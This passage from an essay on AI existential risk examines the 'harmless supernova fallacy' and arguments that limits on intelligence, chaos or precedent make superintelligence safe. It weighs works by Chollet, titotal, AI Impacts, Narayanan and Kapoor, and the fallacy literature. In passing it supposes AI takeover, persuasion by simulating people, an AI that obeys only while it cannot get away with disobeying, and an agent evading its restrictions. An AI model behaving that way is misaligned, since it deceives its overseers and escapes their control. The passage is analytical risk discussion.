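Gwern also points out that AI needn't find perfect solutions to hard problems. The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, quickly becomes intractable in the worst case. Yet people have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible length. Gwern quotes Aaronson's remark that to defeat humanity, robots would "merely need to be smarter than us" and to have better imperfect shortcuts than ours.

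Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's former chief technology officer, comes closest to the varying form. In a passage that Gwern quotes, he wrote that machines could hardly cross rough ground or read people's gestures, and that this wouldn't change soon. Myhrvold was arguing that people will still have work, and these gaps in machines' abilities support that conclusion for as long as they last. But the gaps would protect people from harm only if the harm required the missing skills, and an AI that can't cross rough ground might still be able to break into a bank's computers.

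*Red teaming existential risk from AI* makes an argument of the precedented form. It observes that "the base-rate for human extinction is zero" and argues that estimates of the threat from technology should start there, though it admits that the past is a limited guide. Every living species has the same record, including those about to die out. Laplace's rule of succession wouldn't give zero either. Humans have survived for roughly 2,000 centuries, so the rule puts the chance of extinction in the next century at 1 in 2,002, or about 0.05 percent. That calculation assumes that a century with advanced AI will be like earlier ones, which is the point in dispute.

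The continuous form appears when people dismiss the danger of superintelligence because they don't expect a sudden leap in ability. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* assumes gradual progress and a moderate chance that superintelligence is somewhat kind. Its guess is still that most biological humans would die, or die out, 10 to 80 years later. The guess may be wrong, but someone who rejects it needs a reason beyond gradual progress itself, such as the argument that it gives people time to prepare.

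A 2026 debate about the phrase "loss of control" included an example of both the continuous and undefinable forms of the fallacy. Ball objected to the phrase because many systems and structural forces already act without anyone fully controlling or understanding them. Mowshowitz replied that people still have control in the sense that matters. For instance, if the government barred the investment company BlackRock from buying houses, BlackRock would comply. He also described a common argument, again not Ball's, that because control is a matter of degree and we already lack full control, losing it is fine or the phrase is unusable.

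People also question the word "superintelligence". In the online discussion *Superintelligence–10 Years Later*, one commenter asked, "What constituent things would make up a superintelligence?" The question is reasonable, and becomes the undefinable form of the fallacy only if someone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. Chollet's claim that there is no such thing as general intelligence raised a similar difficulty. Yudkowsky answered that humans have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't, and that Chollet could call the difference whatever he liked.

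People who doubt superintelligence can still worry about harm. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport denies that Anthropic and OpenAI can build a superintelligence, but thinks the attempt can do damage. Barak dislikes the focus on "intelligence" and "consciousness", and compares treating algorithms as people to explaining the weather by gods. He still thinks there is "a nontrivial chance" that we will create a technology that eventually destroys us.

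## Objections, and arguments from limits that can reassure

A reader commenting on Arbital's page asked why the harmless supernova fallacy wasn't just a new kind of straw man, a weak version of an argument that a critic attacks instead of the real one. The reader accepted that quoting well-known people might offend them, but thought it was one of the best ways to show that the fallacy matters.

The complaint about missing quotations is fair, because Yudkowsky's invented speakers make the error easy to see but don't show that anyone commits it. By contrast, the Astral Codex Ten post on the "safe uncertainty fallacy" names the economist Tyler Cowen as someone who commits it, so readers can check the charge against what he wrote.

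Accusing someone of the harmless supernova fallacy attacks a straw man if they have a reason to think the limit is low and the critic ignores that reason, as Yudkowsky did with Chollet's claim that bottlenecks would slow AI early.

The reader's complaint about the new name is weaker, because a name for a special case can be useful. People who hear "false dichotomy" know to look for a third option, and with "harmless supernova" they also know that the option is something limited and deadly. The drawback is that the one name covers arguments that need different answers, such as arguments from limits and arguments from precedent.

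### The fallacy fork

Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci (2015), in *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious*, object to fallacy labels in general with a dilemma they call the Fallacy Fork. A strict definition of a fallacy covers arguments that are clearly invalid but that hardly anyone makes, while a definition loose enough to cover what people really say also includes reasonable arguments.

One of their examples is the fallacy of assuming that whatever came before an event caused it. Hardly anyone believes that. But a person who feels sick a few hours after eating wild mushrooms can sensibly blame the mushrooms, because some are poisonous. The same conclusion would be weaker if the person got airsick easily and was on a plane that had just taken off.

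The same dilemma applies to the harmless supernova fallacy. Hardly anyone believes that everything finite is harmless, but many people believe that AI's abilities have limits low enough for us to cope with. Whether theirs is a good argument depends on their reasons.

Boudry retells the objection for general readers in Persuasion's *The Fallacy Fallacy*. He used to have students look for fallacies in newspapers and political debates, but gave up after a few years because they labelled arguments instead of engaging with them, and most of the fallacies they found turned out not to be fallacies. Some sceptics disagreed with him, and Boudry reports that one of them, Steven Novella, told him he needed to "get out more". A reader of the article took a middle position, that people constantly treat correlation as causation in the sense that they overstate the strength of the evidence. The supernova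 error probably takes that form too, when people give a limit more weight than it deserves.

People can also suggest a bad argument without stating it, which Boudry and colleagues point out lets them deny having made it. Someone who remarks during a discussion of extinction that "superintelligence won't be magic" may leave listeners to conclude that it will be safe. A shortage of explicit quotations therefore doesn't prove that nobody reasons this way.

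They propose asking what else would have to be true for the argument to work, instead of accusing people of fallacies. For an argument from limits, that means asking where the harm threshold is.

### Weak evidence and no evidence

In *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) rate arguments on a scale of strength instead of classing them as valid or fallacious. They use Bayesian probability, so an argument's strength depends on how likely the conclusion was beforehand and how much more likely the evidence would be if the conclusion were true than if it were false.

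They consider the argument that a drug is safe because a test found no toxic effects. Suppose half of all candidate drugs are toxic and 95 percent of the safe ones pass the test:

- If the test catches 90 percent of toxic drugs, a drug that passes has about a 90 percent chance of being safe (0.475 ÷ 0.525).
- If it catches only 10 percent of them, the chance is about 51 percent (0.475 ÷ 0.925).

The argument has the same form in both cases, but in the second it is almost worthless.

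By this standard, the fact that AI's abilities have a limit is no evidence about whether AI is dangerous, because they would have a limit either way. A record of controlling earlier technologies can be weak evidence that we will control AI. Suppose such a record is twice as likely if we will control AI as if we won't, because the competence of governments matters for controlling both AI and earlier technologies. Learning of the record would then cut a 10 percent chance of disaster to about 5 percent.

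Whether 5 percent is low enough depends on how bad the disaster would be. Hahn and Oaksford compare two arguments against legalising cannabis: that it would lead to more heroin use, and that it would lead more people to listen to reggae. Even if both outcomes were equally likely, the heroin argument would be much stronger.

People seem to recognize some of these differences. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, ran experiments on how people judge three textbook fallacies, including arguments from ignorance. Boudry and colleagues take these findings to suggest that people reliably tell good versions of these arguments from bad ones.

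### A limit on what an AI can deduce

A limit can reassure only if it is below the harm threshold by more than the likely error. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) recounts how the designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954, calculated a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. They had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. The fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation.

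Several people have looked for low limits on intelligence. In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined Yudkowsky's conjecture that a superintelligence could think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, after seeing three frames of a falling apple. titotal took this to mean that the AI would consider the theory fairly likely, not just one of countless possibilities.

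titotal agrees that a few frames would reveal a lot. Two frames of a turning apple might be enough to work out that objects have three dimensions, and a third could reveal acceleration. But later frames mostly repeat what the earlier ones contained, and the gravity between small objects is too weak to see.

Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10^-12 newtons. With nothing else acting on them, each would move just over a nanometre in ten seconds. The calculation by titotal leaves out the apples' mass and so gives a smaller distance, but neither distance would be visible on a webcam. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. To measure this kind of attraction, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a purpose-built balance and a case to keep out the air.

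Two falling apples seem to count against Newton's theory of gravity, because they fall side by side instead of towards each other. To reconcile this with the theory, the AI would have to suppose that there is an unseen object more than 10^25 times as massive as an apple. titotal's pictures of an apple and some grass came from computer graphics projects that used neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's, so they could not have contained evidence for either.

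On LessWrong, one commenter replied that general relativity might look about as simple as Newton's theory to a mind fluent in the geometry it uses, so the AI would keep both as candidates. titotal doubted this, because Einstein preferred his theory for reasons that came from other parts of physics and wouldn't be visible in three frames. The commenter declined to defend the claim about three frames, saying that nothing important depended on it.

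titotal makes a strong case that no mind could establish general relativity this way. But the limit applies to a mind that knows nothing else and can only watch. A real AI can read a physics textbook and ask people to run experiments. titotal concedes that a real AI would be far less constrained and doubts that the result will reassure anyone. The more useful finding supports Ball's point about experiments, since some discoveries require special equipment, however clever the discoverer. But that would make no difference to an AI that used what people already know.

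### Chaos and prediction

A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses chaos to argue that some skills have low ceilings. It compares three games. People already play tic-tac-toe perfectly. In chess, computers now play much better than the best humans. In pinball, nobody can plan a shot that bounces more than a few times, and greater intelligence wouldn't help, because the ball's path is chaotic.

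Uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disc, according to a passage quoted in *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*. On a table half a metre wide, someone who knew the ball's position to within a micrometre would lose track of it after about eight hits. Measuring ten thousand times more precisely, to roughly the width of an atom, would add only about six more hits.

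AI Impacts applies the same reasoning to people. Networks of neurons can behave chaotically, often on timescales of less than a second. If that makes it impossible to simulate a particular person accurately, an AI couldn't test thousands of messages on a simulated copy of them and send the one that worked. The page suggests that the limit on persuasion may therefore be fairly low. AI Impacts proposed checking this against the most effective brainwashing that people have managed, but had not done so. In a companion page, *Chaos in Humans* (2023), it accepts that some human behaviour is predictable long in advance. Con artists also persuade people without simulating their brains.

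Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman draw a bolder conclusion from similar premises. They argue that intelligence helps less with long-term goals, because detailed prediction fails and people have to rely on rules of thumb. As evidence, they cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that people using narrow AI systems could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts doubts this, because chief executives may need charisma as well as intelligence, which would also explain the data, and because even a smaller advantage would still favor the superintelligence.

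*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that if chaos made ambitious plans impossible, it would have stopped humans too. To reassure us, someone would have to show that people have already found nearly all the predictable patterns in the world, and explain why we still expect science to advance.

Controlling a chaotic system doesn't always require predicting it. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* similarly argues that someone who keeps adjusting a chaotic system can steer it away from the places where small errors matter most. AI Impacts itself says that a pinball player could do better by avoiding the most chaotic parts of the table.

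Chaos does rule out plans that depend on a long chain of exact predictions, such as altering one person's tone of voice to bring about a particular event months later, but not plans that work whatever the details. An epidemiologist can't say who will catch flu from whom next winter, but can be confident that flu will spread. As with the gaps in machines' abilities that Myhrvold described, a strict limit on one skill limits the total danger only if every route to disaster requires that skill.

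### Chollet's ball

Chollet has since made a different argument from limits. In a post quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he says people are wrong to think intelligence can grow without end. He calls it "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and says that increasing it is more like making a ball rounder than building a taller tower. Once the ball is nearly round, further improvement makes little difference.

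The ratio is of what a mind learns to the experience it needs to learn it. ARC Prize, which runs Chollet's ARC tests, similarly defines intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up new skills. According to Towell, Chollet thinks humans are already close to the optimum. He adds that people can get most of a machine's other advantages, such as perfect recall, by using tools.

Towell supports the claim about human efficiency with scores on ARC-AGI-1, where people got about 85 percent and AI systems got much less. That comparison is out of date, since OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5 percent in December 2024. But o3's score doesn't refute Chollet, because it measures how many puzzles a system solves, not how much experience it needed beforehand.

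Towell accepts that humans learn efficiently but argues that they do so only on the kinds of problems our ancestors faced. People can think about roughly seven things at once. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner still has to consider them a few at a time and may miss a pattern that involves them all. Towell's example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins from interactions among all their parts. Biologists had worked on that problem for decades using supercomputers.

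AlphaFold also shows that an AI doesn't have to learn efficiently to outdo human experts. It learned from more experimentally determined protein structures than any biologist could study in a lifetime. A limit on efficiency doesn't by itself limit ability, just as a car with a bigger tank can go further on the same fuel economy. Even if humans learn with near-optimal efficiency, an AI could overtake us with more data, more copies and faster thinking. For Chollet's limit to reassure us, he would also have to show that those advantages can't take AI past the harm threshold.

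### When gradual change gives people time

In the LessWrong thread about Dean Ball's essay, one commenter argued that gradual progress might matter because, if AI can't become superintelligent within a few years, the dangers of 20 years from now will depend on what people do in the meantime, and they will have time to work things out.

Gradual change therefore helps if people can notice a problem and fix it before an ability reaches the harm threshold. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every year and is now at an eighth of the threshold. It will reach it in three years. A government that needs one year to recognise the problem and another to act will be in time, but one that needs five years won't.

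People did have time to protect the ozone layer. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in fridges and spray cans could destroy ozone. Scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to cut production of the gases. The damage was measurable, and companies could develop substitutes.

Early AI systems might not give such clear warnings. The same commenter noted the possible reply that superintelligence could differ so much from what came before that earlier work wouldn't prepare anyone for it. For example, a weak AI might obey people only because it couldn't get away with disobeying, so its good behaviour would be little evidence of how a stronger one would behave. The commenter also raised the possibility that people could lose power gradually. People who count on having time may also be more willing to let development continue at full speed, which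 would leave them less time.

### When a precedent applies

A precedent is reassuring if the features that made control work before are present again. AI shares some of these features with nuclear weapons. Training the most advanced models takes scarce chips and large data centres, which inspectors could look for much as they look for uranium plants. But a trained model is a file, so anyone who obtains it can copy it, which is impossible with enriched uranium.

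In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes could have serious consequences. The comparison with electricity holds insofar as both technologies require organisations to change how they work. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods to get the most out of electric motors, and a hospital that adopts AI also has to change how its staff work. But software can reach millions of existing computers in a day, and an AI agent may find a way around its restrictions, which an electric motor can't do.

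Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI wouldn't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions put the limit close to trained human performance, and experiments can test them. Even if both are true, they apply to only two skills.

### The reverse error

People can also make the opposite mistake by arguing that AI will cross the harm threshold because nobody has proved that its limits lie below it. This is an argument from ignorance. Hahn and Oaksford give the example "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't." Boudry and colleagues recall that Senator Joseph McCarthy accused people of communist sympathies because nothing in the files disproved the charge.

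The lack of proof for a claim is evidence against it only if we would expect to have the proof by now if the claim were true. Boudry and colleagues apply this test to stories of secret cults that sacrificed babies. If the stories were true, police would have found bodies or records of missing infants, so the lack of them is good evidence against the stories. But even if AI will turn out to be harmless, we wouldn't expect to have a proof of that yet, because the most advanced systems don't exist yet, so the lack of one is very weak evidence either way.

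*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* comes close to this error. It begins by stating that the limits from chaos don't prevent a superintelligence from outsmarting humanity and taking over, but its arguments support only the weaker claim that nobody has shown these limits would prevent it.

People can still reasonably demand evidence of safety before anyone builds a more powerful AI, even if they don't believe disaster is likely. They are deciding who should bear the risk while the facts are unknown. Regulators, for example, keep untested drugs off the market without concluding that all of them are poisonous.
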